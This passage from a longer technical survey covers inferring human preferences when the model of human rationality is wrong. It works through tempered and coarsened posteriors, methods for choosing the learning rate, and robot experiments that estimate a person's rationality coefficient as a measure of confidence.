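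The last step, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture, is that the explanation people would endorse is longer than the three in the table. One reason is that real biases are detailed. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A faithful planner would have to contain such facts. They also note that people disagree about what counts as rational, across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier answers. Finally, nobody has found a simple recipe for the split despite a very long search.

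### Replies to the argument

The conjecture is the weakest step. Human biases can be complicated without there being a shorter description of human behaviour. If wants and biases produce the behaviour, its shortest description may include them, and the three explanations in the table would then be slightly longer than the true one. The reasoning also seems to prove too much, because it would apply to physics as well, where a "law" that just lists every event could compete with real laws.

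The two cases differ, though, because an agent that could predict a person's every choice would still not know which part of its model represents the goals it should serve, whereas a physicist who could predict every event, including those under conditions that never arise, would have little left to find out.

The sign problem remains even if the conjecture is false. Under a prior that halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit of program, a reversal that added ten bits to the program would give the opposite reward about a thousandth of the true reward's weight. That might be tolerable. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open question.

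Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inference is hopeless. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set will be enough.

Shah and colleagues tested two sets of assumptions. In both, a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One adds that the person is close to optimal, and the other that the agent knows the reward in some of the tasks. The researchers simulated twelve kinds of people moving through random 14 × 14 grids with seven reward squares each. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged risks or gave in to temptation, and half of the twelve also chose noisily. The researchers used a neural network to model the person's planning, and measured how much of the available reward an agent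 would earn by acting on the reward it had inferred.

| What the agent assumed | Share of the maximum reward, averaged over all simulated people |
|---|---|
| Only that the person plans the same way in every task | 2.6% |
| The person is optimal | 67.0% |
| The person follows the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| The person is near optimal, with the planner then adjusted to fit | 86.4% |
| The reward is known in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |

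The first row is what we would expect from the theorem, and fairly weak assumptions recover most of the loss. However, approximating the planner with a neural network lowers the score. For an optimal demonstrator, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the score from about 87% to 98.1%, so in that case the approximation lost more than the learning gained. The experiments also used simulated people in small grids, and Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

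### When better predictions give worse inferences

Milli and Dragan (2019) proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that choosing the human model that best predicts behaviour can mean choosing the wrong one for inferring rewards. They investigated this after finding that giving a robot a more predictive model of people who were trying to teach it did not improve its reward inference.

They distinguish two scores. The predictive likelihood is the probability a model gives to the observed behaviour when the reward is known. The inferential likelihood is the probability the agent gives to the true rewards after applying Bayes' rule to the behaviour. Their counterexample has two rewards with equal prior probability, three possible behaviours and nine observations.

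| True reward | Behaviour | Times observed | Probability under model 1 | Probability under model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | x₁ | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| θ₁ | x₂ | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| θ₁ | x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| θ₂ | x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| θ₂ | x₂ | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| θ₂ | x₃ | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 has a predictive likelihood of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³ and model 2 of (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵, so the data are four times as probable under model 1. Model 1 also matches the observed frequencies exactly, so it would pass any check based on them.

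For inference, only x₂ matters, because x₁ and x₃ each reveal the reward with certainty under both models. Under model 1, x₂ is equally probable for both rewards and the agent stays at 50%. Three observations of x₂ give an inferential likelihood of (1/2)³ = 1/8. Under model 2, x₂ points to θ₂ with probability 2/3, which is right twice and wrong once, for (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27. That is higher than 1/8, so the worse predictor is better at inferring the reward. (The paper prints the last figure with a cube in place of the square, which would reverse the result, but its own tables give 4/27.)

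The example works because the agent's prior is wrong. It treats the two rewards as equally common, but θ₂ is the true reward in six of the nine cases. Model 2 exaggerates how strongly x₂ points to θ₂, which happens to compensate for the wrong prior. With the correct prior of 1/3 and 2/3, model 1 would score 4/27 and model 2 only 16/125, so the better predictor would again score higher. If the prior and the human model are both exactly right, no other human model can score higher on average. A better predictor can score lower when another part of the problem is wrong, or when every available model is wrong and the best predictor is good at predicting things that have little to do with the reward.

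Shah and colleagues' experiments include a case of this second kind. Their agent that learned the planner and reward together from scratch predicted 72.4% of an optimal demonstrator's actions on new grids but obtained only 2.6% of the reward. An agent given the exact planner predicted 25.7% of the actions and obtained 98.1% of the reward. Prediction scores are held down because several actions are often equally good in these grids, but the first agent was still better at predicting actions and far worse at inferring the reward.

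Hong and colleagues conclude that refining the human model improves the inferred reward as long as their assumptions hold. Their theorem gives an upper bound on the reward error, so a better model lowers the bound but can still increase the error itself. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting the model directly to inferential likelihood, but this is harder to compute because of the sum over rewards in the denominator, and it requires data for which the true reward is already known.

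### Data that can expose a hidden bias

The most direct test is a choice between a one-dollar and a two-dollar prize. Suppose the person who chose A 17 times is offered this choice 20 times, with the smaller prize in A's place on the menu, and takes the smaller prize 17 times. No other reward can explain this. If a dollar counts as one unit of reward, the agent can estimate that the person overlooks the second item about 83% of the time. When the agent reinterprets the original data with this estimate, each choice of A adds 0.14 to the log-odds for θ_A, and each choice of B still subtracts 2. The total falls from 28 to −3.6, which makes the agent 97% sure of θ_B.

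Changing the situation is sometimes enough to show that the model doesn't fit. If the person overlooks whichever option comes second and the designer varies the order, the person will pick A about 85% of the time when it comes first and 2% of the time when it comes second. The Boltzmann model predicts the same rate in both positions, so it will fail a check that compares them, even though it passed a check on the total count when A always came first.

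If an agent knows about a person's bias, the bias can help it infer what they value. *Human irrationality* describes a person who must choose whether to pass near a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so an agent can't tell from their behaviour which one they value more. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the one they value more.

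Different types of feedback can check each other, provided the agent doesn't simply pool them. Suppose the agent follows the 17 choices of A and 3 of B by asking the person directly, on five occasions, which of the two they prefer, and the person answers B each time. If the agent adds these answers to its posterior under the same model, the log-odds fall from 28 to 18 and it remains all but certain of θ_A. If it checks the answers separately, it finds that five answers of B have a probability of about 1 in 42,000 under θ_A and 53% under θ_B. The model must be wrong about the choices, the answers or both. (Five answers from one person are less independent than this calculation assumes, so the real conflict is weaker.)

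Deciding whether to believe people's answers or their actions requires an assumption. Trusting the answers seems reasonable here, because people are less likely to overlook an option when the question names both. But answering is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too. They note that people's reports of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

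Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking at how a person decides. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, which loses only if he holds one particular pair. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence to mean that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same call. An observer could tell them apart by seeing whether Alice was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, as long as the observer had correctly identified which part of her thinking stood for which. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would also help, though Armstrong and Mindermann add that interpreting such behaviour already relies on many normative assumptions.

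## Tempering the update

An agent that cannot repair its human model can still let each choice count for less. It raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior:

P_η(θ | data) = P(data | θ)^η P(θ) / Σ P(data | θ′)^η P(θ′)

Statisticians call the result a tempered or power posterior. At η = 1 it is the ordinary posterior, and at η = 0 the agent ignores the data and keeps its prior. The power scales how far each choice moves the log-odds, so at η = 0.2 each choice moves them a fifth as far as under ordinary updating.

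In the running example, a person who prefers B often overlooks it and picks A in 12 of 20 choices. Ordinary updating with β = 2 gives log-odds of 8 for θ_A, the wrong hypothesis, which is a probability of 0.9997. With η = 0.2, the log-odds are 1.6 and the probability is 0.83, a more sensible reaction to 12 out of 20. But if the person keeps picking A at the same rate, the log-odds reach 16 after 200 choices, and the agent gives only about a one in nine million chance that θ_A is wrong. A fixed η of 0.2 only delays the error, since the agent becomes equally sure of the wrong hypothesis after five times as many choices.

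If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, θ_A remains more probable than θ_B at every η above zero. Tempering can still bring the agent closer to the belief it should have. *Robust discovery of mutational signatures using power posteriors*, which applies the method to patterns of mutation in DNA, cites a result by Medina and colleagues that tempering a wrong model's posterior brings it closer to the posterior of a more flexible, correct model. An agent that knew about the inattention would be 99.998% sure of θ_B after the 20 choices. Ordinary updating leaves θ_B with 0.03%, tempering at η = 0.2 leaves it with 17%, and ignoring the choices altogether leaves it with 50%, the closest of the three.

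### Where the formula comes from

The tempered posterior is the best compromise between two demands on the agent's new belief. It should favour hypotheses that fit the data, and it should not stray far from the prior. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, put this as a minimisation. Write ν for a candidate belief and ℓ(θ) for the loss of hypothesis θ, a number that is higher the worse θ fits the data. The agent picks the ν that minimises

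L(ν) = Σ ν(θ) ℓ(θ) + Σ ν(θ) ln( ν(θ) / P(θ) )

The first sum is the expected loss under ν, and the second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of ν from the prior. For the tempered posterior, the loss is ℓ(θ) = −η ln P(data | θ). Substituting it and collecting the logarithms gives

L(ν) = Σ ν(θ) ln( ν(θ) / ( P(data | θ)^η P(θ) ) )

Apart from a constant that does not depend on ν, this is the divergence of ν from the tempered posterior, so the tempered posterior minimises it.

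With η = 0.2 and the 20 choices, the loss is 3.71 for θ_A and 5.31 for θ_B. An agent that stays at 50% has an average loss of 4.51 and no penalty for leaving the prior. One that becomes certain of θ_A has a loss of 3.71 and a penalty of 0.69, for a total of 4.40. At 83%, the total is 4.22, the lowest of any belief. Raising η makes the losses larger relative to the penalty and moves the minimum towards certainty.

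Bissiri and colleagues chose the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the penalty because they require coherence, meaning that an agent should end with the same belief whether it takes two observations one after the other or both together. They prove that only this divergence meets the requirement.

The derivation explains the shape of the formula but gives no reason to set η below 1. Bissiri and colleagues hold that when the loss is the negative log-likelihood, its scale is already fixed and the update is fully specified, even if the model is wrong. They think the weight on the data needs choosing only for other kinds of loss, such as the distance between a guess and an observation. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) instead distinguishes ordinary Bayesian updating, where the probability model fixes the scale, from updating by losses, where η is part of how someone has specified the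 decision. On that account, the 83% depends on how far someone decides to trust the choices, and it has no meaning as a probability until someone justifies that decision.

### Letting the power fall as data accumulate

Coarsening supplies such a justification. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, suppose that there is an ideal set of data that follows the model exactly, and that the agent sees a slightly corrupted version of it. Conditioning on the observed data as if they were the ideal data is then a mistake. The agent should condition on what it knows, which is that the ideal data lie within some divergence R of the observed data. It seldom knows R, so Miller and Dunson give R an exponential distribution with mean 1/a. (They write α for a.)

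Computing this posterior directly would be slow, but they show that tempering approximates it, with

η = a / (a + n)

where n is the number of observations. Two things separate the hypothesis from the observed frequencies. Sampling noise has a variance that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the corruption contributes a variance in proportion to 1/a that no amount of data removes. Adding the two gives 1/n + 1/a, which is the variance that a sample of size ηn would have on its own. The agent therefore updates as if it had seen ηn observations, a number that grows with n but never reaches a.

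In the running example, the four rules below give these probabilities for θ_A when 60% of the choices are A:

| Choices observed | η = 1 | η = 0.2 | Coarsening, a = 10 | Coarsening, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.9997 | 0.83 | 0.935 | 0.64 |
| 200 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 0.978 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.65 |

At n = 20 choices, coarsening with a = 10 uses a power of 1/3, which is less cautious than the fixed power of 0.2. Coarsening becomes more cautious than the fixed power once n exceeds 40.

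Unlike a bare η, a has a direct meaning. It is the maximum number of observations' worth of evidence that the agent will ever take from data of this kind, and 1/a is the divergence it expects between what the person would ideally have chosen and what they did choose. The real person's behaviour diverges by 0.65 from what θ_B, the true hypothesis, predicts. An agent that expected a divergence of about that size would use a = 1.5, as in the last column, and would never be more than 65% sure of θ_A. An agent with a = 10 expects a divergence of 0.1, which is much too small for this person.

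Miller and Dunson demonstrate the method on coin flips. A team testing whether a coin is fair expects recording errors to shift the proportion of heads by about 0.02, so it sets a = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250 in advance. When the coin is fair but the corrupted records show 51% heads, the ordinary posterior probability of fairness is high at first but falls towards zero as n grows. Under the coarsened posterior, the formula gives fairness a probability of about 96% in the limit of unlimited data. If the records show 56% heads, a shift well beyond the tolerance, the formula gives fairness a probability of less than 1%.

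Coarsening completely fixes one fault of the agent in the running example. When the person picks A half the time, ordinary updating usually leaves the agent nearly certain of one hypothesis by chance. With coarsening at a = 10, the agent is 99.97% sure of either hypothesis after 100 choices in fewer than one run in 10,000, and its belief drifts back towards 50% as more choices arrive.

It also lets the agent's prior keep affecting its conclusion, however many choices it sees. Suppose the agent starts 90% sure of θ_B for other reasons. Ordinary updating makes it more than 99% sure of θ_A after 20 choices. With tempering and unlimited choices, it ends 86% sure of θ_A if a = 10, but remains 83% sure of θ_B if a = 1.5.

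When the human model is correct, tempering leaves the agent less certain than it could be. Miller and Dunson say the main disadvantage of the coarsened posterior is that it is sometimes less concentrated than one would like, for instance when the model is less wrong than expected. The loss is slight when the hypotheses predict very different behaviour. If a person wants A and picks it 88% of the time, an agent with a = 10 still becomes more than 99.9999% confident that they want A. The loss is severe when the hypotheses predict nearly the same behaviour. If A is worth either 0.1 more or 0.1 less than B, a correctly modelled person picks the better option 55% of the time. Ordinary updating would settle which is better after a few thousand choices, but an agent with a = 10 can't get past 55% confidence, because ten choices' worth of evidence is too little to detect so small a difference.

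The power also depends on how many choices the agent has seen in total, which makes the rule easy to misapply. If the agent coarsens the 20 choices as two batches of ten, each with η = 10/20, it ends with a probability of 0.982 instead of the correct 0.935. Coarsening them one at a time gives 0.9993. The agent has to keep the whole record, or at least the untempered log-likelihoods and the count, and recompute from the prior each time.

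### Lowering β is a different repair

When the agent considers only θ_A and θ_B, tempering at η = 0.2 gives the same answer as lowering the rationality coefficient from 2 to 0.4, because both cut the log-odds from 8 to 1.6. The two methods differ once the agent considers a third hypothesis.

Add an indifferent hypothesis, under which A and B are worth the same, and give all three a prior of one third. The indifferent person picks A half the time at any β. After the same 12 choices of A and 8 of B, the posteriors are:

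| Hypothesis | β = 2, η = 1 | β = 2, η = 0.2 | β = 0.4, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worth 1 more | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| B is worth 1 more (true) | below 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| No difference | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

Tempering leaves the indifferent hypothesis in front and reduces its lead. Lowering β puts θ_A in front.

The normaliser accounts for the difference. Lowering β to ηβ changes the model's predictions, so the choice probabilities under each hypothesis need a new denominator to add up to one. A person who wants A is now expected to pick it 60% of the time, which matches the 12 out of 20 the agent sees. Tempering raises the whole original fraction, including its denominator, to a power. A person who wants A is still expected to pick it 88% of the time, so 12 out of 20 is still a poor match, but the misfit carries less weight. The two repairs agreed before because the denominators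 for θ_A and θ_B are equal by symmetry and cancel out of the odds.

With more data, the repairs lead to different conclusions. After 200 choices at the same rate, tempering makes the agent 99.99% sure that the person is indifferent, while the lower β makes it 98% sure that the person wants A. Both conclusions are wrong, but an agent that believes the person is indifferent is less likely to insist on A.

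Which repair to use depends on what the agent has reason to doubt. A lower β is right for a person who makes more of the errors the Boltzmann model describes, and an agent can estimate β from the person's behaviour. Tempering suits an agent that thinks its model is wrong in a way it cannot describe, or that it is counting the same evidence more than once. If a person decides between A and B each morning and then makes that choice five times, 200 recorded choices contain only 40 decisions. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/5 gives exactly the posterior for those 40 decisions. Lowering β would wrongly treat each decision as less reliable.

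### The two roles of β in inverse reward design

Inverse reward design, which infers the true reward from a written proxy, contains both repairs under a single symbol. In the exact posterior of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, β is a rationality coefficient. It appears in the exponent and again inside the normaliser:

P(θ | w) ∝ P(θ) exp(β θ · φ_w) / Σ exp(β θ · φ_w′)

Here φ_w denotes the expected feature totals that a robot optimising the written proxy w collects in the training environment, and the sum runs over the possible proxies w′.

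One of the paper's two approximations avoids planning for every possible proxy by summing over trajectories ξ instead:

P(θ | w) ∝ P(θ) [ exp(θ · φ_w) / Σ exp(θ · φ(ξ)) ]^β

The bracket is the likelihood of one demonstration under the maximum-entropy model of behaviour, and β is now an exponent on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues interpret β as the number of demonstrations the agent pretends to have received, all with the feature totals φ_w. The more the agent trusts the designer's skill, the more demonstrations it pretends to have. A β below 1 tempers the update by giving less weight to the single demonstration that the proxy stands for, and a β above 1 gives it more weight.

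The two readings can give very different results. Take the simplified flight-shopping example, with one possible proxy for each of two flights, in which the designer's proxy buys the $7 nonstop and not the $6 flight with a layover. One hypothesis is that she would pay $5 to avoid a layover. Another is that she would pay $1, which makes the two flights equally good to her. The odds in favour of $5, starting from equal priors, are:

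| β | β as rationality (exact) | β as a power (approximation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 10 | 2 to 1 | about 850 to 1 |

However skilled she is, a designer who finds the flights equally good will write this proxy half the time, so one proxy can never count against that hypothesis by more than 2 to 1. With β = 10, the approximation treats the proxy as ten separate demonstrations of choosing a nonstop flight, which would be strong evidence. An agent that uses the approximation with a high β therefore becomes overconfident about anything the designer was nearly indifferent to. A value of β estimated as a rationality level does not carry over to the approximation.

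The researchers ran simulations with both this approximation and another that samples possible proxies, but they did not vary β. Their results therefore do not show how well the power guards against a wrong model of the designer.

### Choosing η by predictive performance

Giving η a prior and updating it along with everything else is not a workable way to find it. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025) note in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* that the same data cannot be used to estimate both η and the parameters in this way. Grünwald and van Ommen tried a version of this approach in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* and found that it did not reduce the influence of the data nearly enough. They proposed a procedure called SafeBayes instead.

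Their test case is a regression with an unsuitable model. For each data point they toss a fair coin. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1 and y is noise around zero. On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The candidate curves are polynomials of degree up to 50, including the correct one, a flat line at zero. The model's only error is to assume that the noise is equally large everywhere.

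With 100 points, about half of them at the origin, the ordinary posterior favours wiggly curves and predicts badly. As the sample grows, it moves to polynomials of higher and higher degree. Removing the points at the origin fixes the problem, even though the right curve, a flat line, passes through all of them. A mixture of wiggly curves that all pass near the origin and spread out elsewhere can imitate noise that vanishes at the origin, which no single curve in the model can do. The mixture therefore gives the data a higher probability than the flat line does, even though each curve in it predicts y less well.

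SafeBayes chooses η with a test that removes this advantage of the mixture. According to *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (Tanaka, 2026), it scores the observations in sequence, averaging the loss on each one over the posterior based on the earlier data, and chooses the η with the lowest total loss. Averaging the losses of the separate hypotheses is stricter than scoring their combined prediction. In the regression, SafeBayes chooses an η of about 0.4 and predicts about as well as ordinary Bayes trained only on the points that fit the model.

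In the wider set of experiments, SafeBayes clearly beat ordinary Bayes and cross-validation when the model was wrong, and it was hardly worse than ordinary Bayes when the model was right. One of its four versions was uncompetitive. All the experiments used simulated data, and Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to see whether real data behave similarly.

SafeBayes would not help the agent in the running example. It chooses η to move the posterior directly to the hypothesis that predicts best, and θ_A predicts the person's choices better than θ_B does.

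### Choosing η by information or coverage

A second family of methods aims to restore properties that a posterior has when the model is correct. According to Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, Holmes and Walker (2017) choose the weight η so that the tempered and ordinary updates yield the same expected gain in information. Bissiri and colleagues suggest a related but cruder rule, which sets the weight so that, before any data arrive, the expected loss from the data equals the expected loss from departing from the prior's most probable value. If an agent's hypotheses all start out equally probable, the second loss is zero, so the weight is also zero and the agent never learns. Bissiri and colleagues advise against using the rule with a flat prior.

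Onizuka's own method compares two kinds of spread. The width of the tempered posterior depends on J, the curvature of the average loss at its minimum, which measures how sharply the data single out the best value. The amount by which the estimate would vary between samples also depends on I, which measures how much the slope of the loss varies from one observation to the next. If the model is correct and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the two are equal. For a single parameter, the calibrated rate is

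η = J / I

Here the slope varies more than the model implies, so I exceeds J and η falls below 1. With several parameters, J and I are matrices, and Onizuka gives a closed formula for η that depends on weights the user chooses. One choice of weights never gives a higher η than an earlier rule by Lyddon and colleagues (2019), so its posterior is never more concentrated in large samples.

Coverage matching is a more direct way to choose η. A 95% credible interval is a range to which the posterior gives 95% probability, and its coverage is how often such intervals contain the target when someone repeats the study. Too large an η makes the intervals too narrow, so they miss the target too often, and too small an η makes them wider than necessary. Syring and Martin (2019) estimate coverage by resampling the original data with replacement many times, computing an interval from each resample, and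 counting how many contain the estimate from the original data. They adjust η until that share is close to 95%.

In Tanaka's experiments, this needed a median of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 posterior fits, depending on the problem, while his replacement needs two. It computes how sensitive the posterior mean is to the weight on each observation, uses this to estimate how much the mean would vary between samples of data, and sets η so that the posterior variance matches that variation. Sugasawa (2026), in *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting*, keeps the coverage criterion but reuses one set of posterior draws. He gives the observations random weights instead of resampling them, reweights the draws to match, and runs a new simulation only when too few draws still have much weight.

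No method has come out best for every purpose. Onizuka reports that Wu and Martin's 2023 comparison found none that resolves severe misspecification in every case, although Syring and Martin's method tends to do well on coverage. Sugasawa reads the same comparison as favouring coverage matching over the information-based rules. Of the newer methods, Tanaka's generally reaches coverage near 95% in simulations, but it falls short in quantile regression when samples are small. One or two further rounds of adjustment sometimes help there.

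A single η also cannot give every interval the right coverage. Tanaka's target differs from one quantity to another, so the power that calibrates the weight on grass in a robot's reward may be wrong for the weight on travel time. Sugasawa's method averages coverage over the parameters, so one interval can be too narrow and another too wide. Syring and Martin's η can change with the requested coverage level, so an agent that needs both an 80% and a 95% interval may end up with two different posteriors from the same data.

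For reward inference, the larger difficulty is that all these methods calibrate the posterior around the value that best fits the data under the assumed loss, which may not be the true reward. If the agent in the running example can infer any difference in reward, it concludes that A is worth 0.2 more than B, which fits the choices perfectly. J and I are then equal, so the formula gives η = 1. The agent would have well-calibrated intervals around 0.2, although B is in fact worth 1 more than A.

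This kind of calibration does account for a person who decides each morning and repeats the choice five times. If the agent treats each morning as one unit, the slope summed over a morning has five times the variance that independent choices would produce, so η is 1/5. Tanaka describes an extension of his method to clustered data like this.

### Held-out data and the step to rewards

The remaining approach holds out some data and picks the η that performs best on it. Lee and colleagues define two scores. When the goal is to estimate parameters, they score the joint probability that the tempered posterior gives to the whole held-out set. With many held-out observations, this is approximately the same as scoring the probability of the best-fitting parameter value. When the goal is prediction, they score each held-out observation separately and sum the scores. They then put a prior on η and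 update it on these scores. This is legitimate because the held-out data played no part in the original posterior.

The two scores can lead to different powers, and the predictive one can be uninformative. Lee and colleagues cite McLatchie and colleagues (2025), who found that, for large samples, predictions hardly depend on η within a fixed range. With that much data, the posterior is so narrow that its exact width makes little difference to the next prediction. An agent could therefore find that every η in that range predicts the person's next choice equally well, even though its certainty about the reward would vary greatly with η. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, tempered and other generalised posteriors outperformed ordinary Bayesian inference on simulated test data. In a large text-analysis problem, the method chose optimal or nearly optimal settings.

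An agent that chooses its own questions needs a value of η before it has any data. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, study this problem for scientific experiments and report that very few methods exist for it. In one simulation, an experimenter repeatedly chooses where to measure in order to find two hidden sources of a signal. When some readings are corrupted, ordinary Bayesian design fails to find both sources because it uses the wrong model both to draw conclusions and to decide where to measure. Using a generalised update for both steps finds them. Their main method replaces the likelihood with a loss that gives less weight to outlying readings, so its success is not evidence for simply raising the likelihood to a power.

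The evidence for coarsening and for all of these ways of setting η comes from statistical experiments on coin flips, regressions, classification, mixtures and text, in which no agent has to infer what a person wants. Inverse reward design does use a power in reward inference, but to express trust in the designer's skill, and its experiments do not test whether the power protects against a wrong model. The statistical evidence applies best to faults that the two fields share, such as repeated observations and small distortions. It is little help with systematic bias, because the statistical methods aim at the best-fitting parameter, while the agent needs the true reward.

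Held-out data can close that gap if they come from tasks where the agent already knows what the person wants. Suppose that in the test with the one-dollar and two-dollar prizes, the inattentive person takes the smaller prize 12 times out of 20. The agent can score each η by the probability that the tempered posterior gives to the true preference, two dollars over one. This probability is 0.0003 at η = 1 and 0.17 at η = 0.2. It is highest at η = 0, where the agent ignores the choices and stays at its prior of 0.5. The test shows that choices made in this way would not help the agent learn what the person wants, whatever weight it gave them.

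## Averaging over several models of human rationality

An agent that doubts its human model can keep several models in play, give each a probability, and update those probabilities together with its beliefs about the reward. In the simplest version, the models are Boltzmann models that differ only in β. The agent's hypotheses are then pairs, each made of a reward θ and a rationality coefficient β, and Bayes' rule applies to the pairs:

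P(θ, β | data) ∝ P(data | θ, β) P(θ) P(β)

To find out what it believes about the reward alone, the agent sums over β:

P(θ | data) = Σ P(θ | β, data) P(β | data)

Each value of β leads to its own conclusion about the reward, weighted in proportion to how well that β explains the data.

In the running example, a person who prefers B often overlooks it and picks A in 12 of 20 choices. Suppose the agent considers β = 0.4 and β = 2 and starts with equal probabilities on all four pairs:

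| Reward | β | Predicted rate of choosing A | Probability after 20 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ_A | 0.4 | 60% | 82.8% |
| θ_B (true) | 0.4 | 40% | 16.7% |
| θ_A | 2 | 88% | 0.5% |
| θ_B (true) | 2 | 12% | 0.0002% |

The agent is 83% sure of θ_A, compared with 99.97% if it had assumed β = 2 throughout, and β = 2 keeps only 0.5% of the weight. Tempering with η = 0.2 also gave 83%, but someone had to choose η, whereas here the person's choices lower the agent's trust. Choices can also raise it. If the person had picked A 18 times out of 20, β = 2 would end with 99% of the weight and the agent would be 99.998% sure of θ_A.

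The benefit disappears with more data, and after 200 choices at the same rate the agent is as certain of θ_A as it was with tempering. Adding a model of a person who chooses at random (β = 0) to the list slows this down. The agent is then 66% sure of θ_A after 20 choices and 98% sure after 200. But a longer list of values for β cannot lead the agent to θ_B, because every model on the list is a Boltzmann model and none of them can explain a steady majority for the worse option.

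### Low β as a warning sign

In 2020, Bobu and colleagues used the joint update to let a robot notice when the reward a person has in mind is missing from its list. If the right reward is on the list, the person's behaviour should look nearly optimal under it, and a high β will fit. If it is missing, the behaviour looks poor under every candidate, and only a low β fits. They call the inferred β the robot's situational confidence. At β = 0 every reward predicts the same behaviour, so the person's input doesn't change the robot's beliefs about the reward. A robot could also stop and ask for clarification whenever the most probable β is below some threshold for every reward.

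Because β has meaning only relative to the size of the rewards, they first fixed the length of the weight vector θ.

The test robot, a seven-jointed arm, had to carry a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. It had 19 candidate rewards, which gave different weights to efficient motion, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. It paired each reward with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. The normaliser covers every trajectory the person could have shown, so the researchers approximated it with 1,500 samples. Twelve people then guided the arm by hand in each of four situations.

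In the first situation, people kept the cup away from the laptop, a preference the robot's rewards could express. Ten of the twelve demonstrations led to a high β on the right reward. When the robot pooled all twelve, it still found the right reward, but the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for the best single demonstration, because two people had passed too close to the laptop. In the second situation, people kept the cup away from their own bodies, a preference that none of the listed rewards covered. The robot ended up with roughly equal probabilities on all the rewards and low values of β, as the researchers had hoped.

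The other two situations went less well. In the first, people again kept the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position, where some of the paths that did this also avoided the laptop. From one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. In the second, people were to keep the cup near the table. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table at every moment, so the ideal demonstration would drop the arm to the table at once and slide it along. Most people lowered it gradually, as one would with coffee, so a single demonstration looked too noisy to interpret, though all twelve together indicated the right reward.

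A robot that someone pushes in the middle of a task has less time to think. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, had already found the joint update too slow for this case, since the weights are continuous and there may be many of them. They split it into two steps. The first assumes that the person decides how the trajectory should change and then pushes as gently as will do it. In the notation of the 2020 paper, the estimate of β is

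β̂ = k / (2λ (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the push the person gave, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of a push and λ is the weight on effort. Someone who wants the arm nearer the table pushes straight down, so u is close to u* and β̂ is high. If a mostly sideways push lowers the arm a little, it was much harder than it needed to be for that effect, so β̂ is low and the person probably wanted something else.

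In the second step, the robot turns β̂ into a probability p that the push concerned a feature it knows, and scales its learning by p:

new weights = old weights − α p (features after the push − features before)

The update has a minus sign because the weights are costs, and α sets the step size. With p = 1 this is the usual update from corrections, and with p = 0 the robot learns nothing from the push. To relate β̂ to p, the researchers told 12 people what to correct and recorded their pushes. β̂ was significantly higher for pushes about a known feature. Pushes about an unknown feature still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things people did not mean to teach it.

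A user study compared this method with one that used a fixed β. Twelve people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, each tried both methods on four tasks. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In one task of each pair, the robot's rewards included the feature that needed correcting. The researchers showed each participant the robot's default path and the path they should teach it, so that everyone had the same goal.

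When the feature was missing, the robot with the estimated β had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), measured as the difference between the features of its path and those of the desired one. Its weights also moved around less. When the feature was present, the two methods did not differ significantly on either measure. A large loss from estimating β is therefore unlikely, but a study with 12 participants could have missed a small one. In the survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the estimated β and rated the two methods about the same on completing the task and understanding what they wanted.

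Bobu and colleagues describe the laptop failure as an example of their method's main limitation. The person may want something that is not on the robot's list of rewards, but a reward on the list may still explain the input fairly well, and the robot then mistakes the missing hypothesis for slight noise. A longer list increases this risk because it is more likely to contain a plausible wrong reward. Bobu and colleagues expect that only plentiful and varied input would expose the error. They also acknowledge that the robot cannot tell from a low β whether the list is incomplete or the Boltzmann model is wrong about the person.

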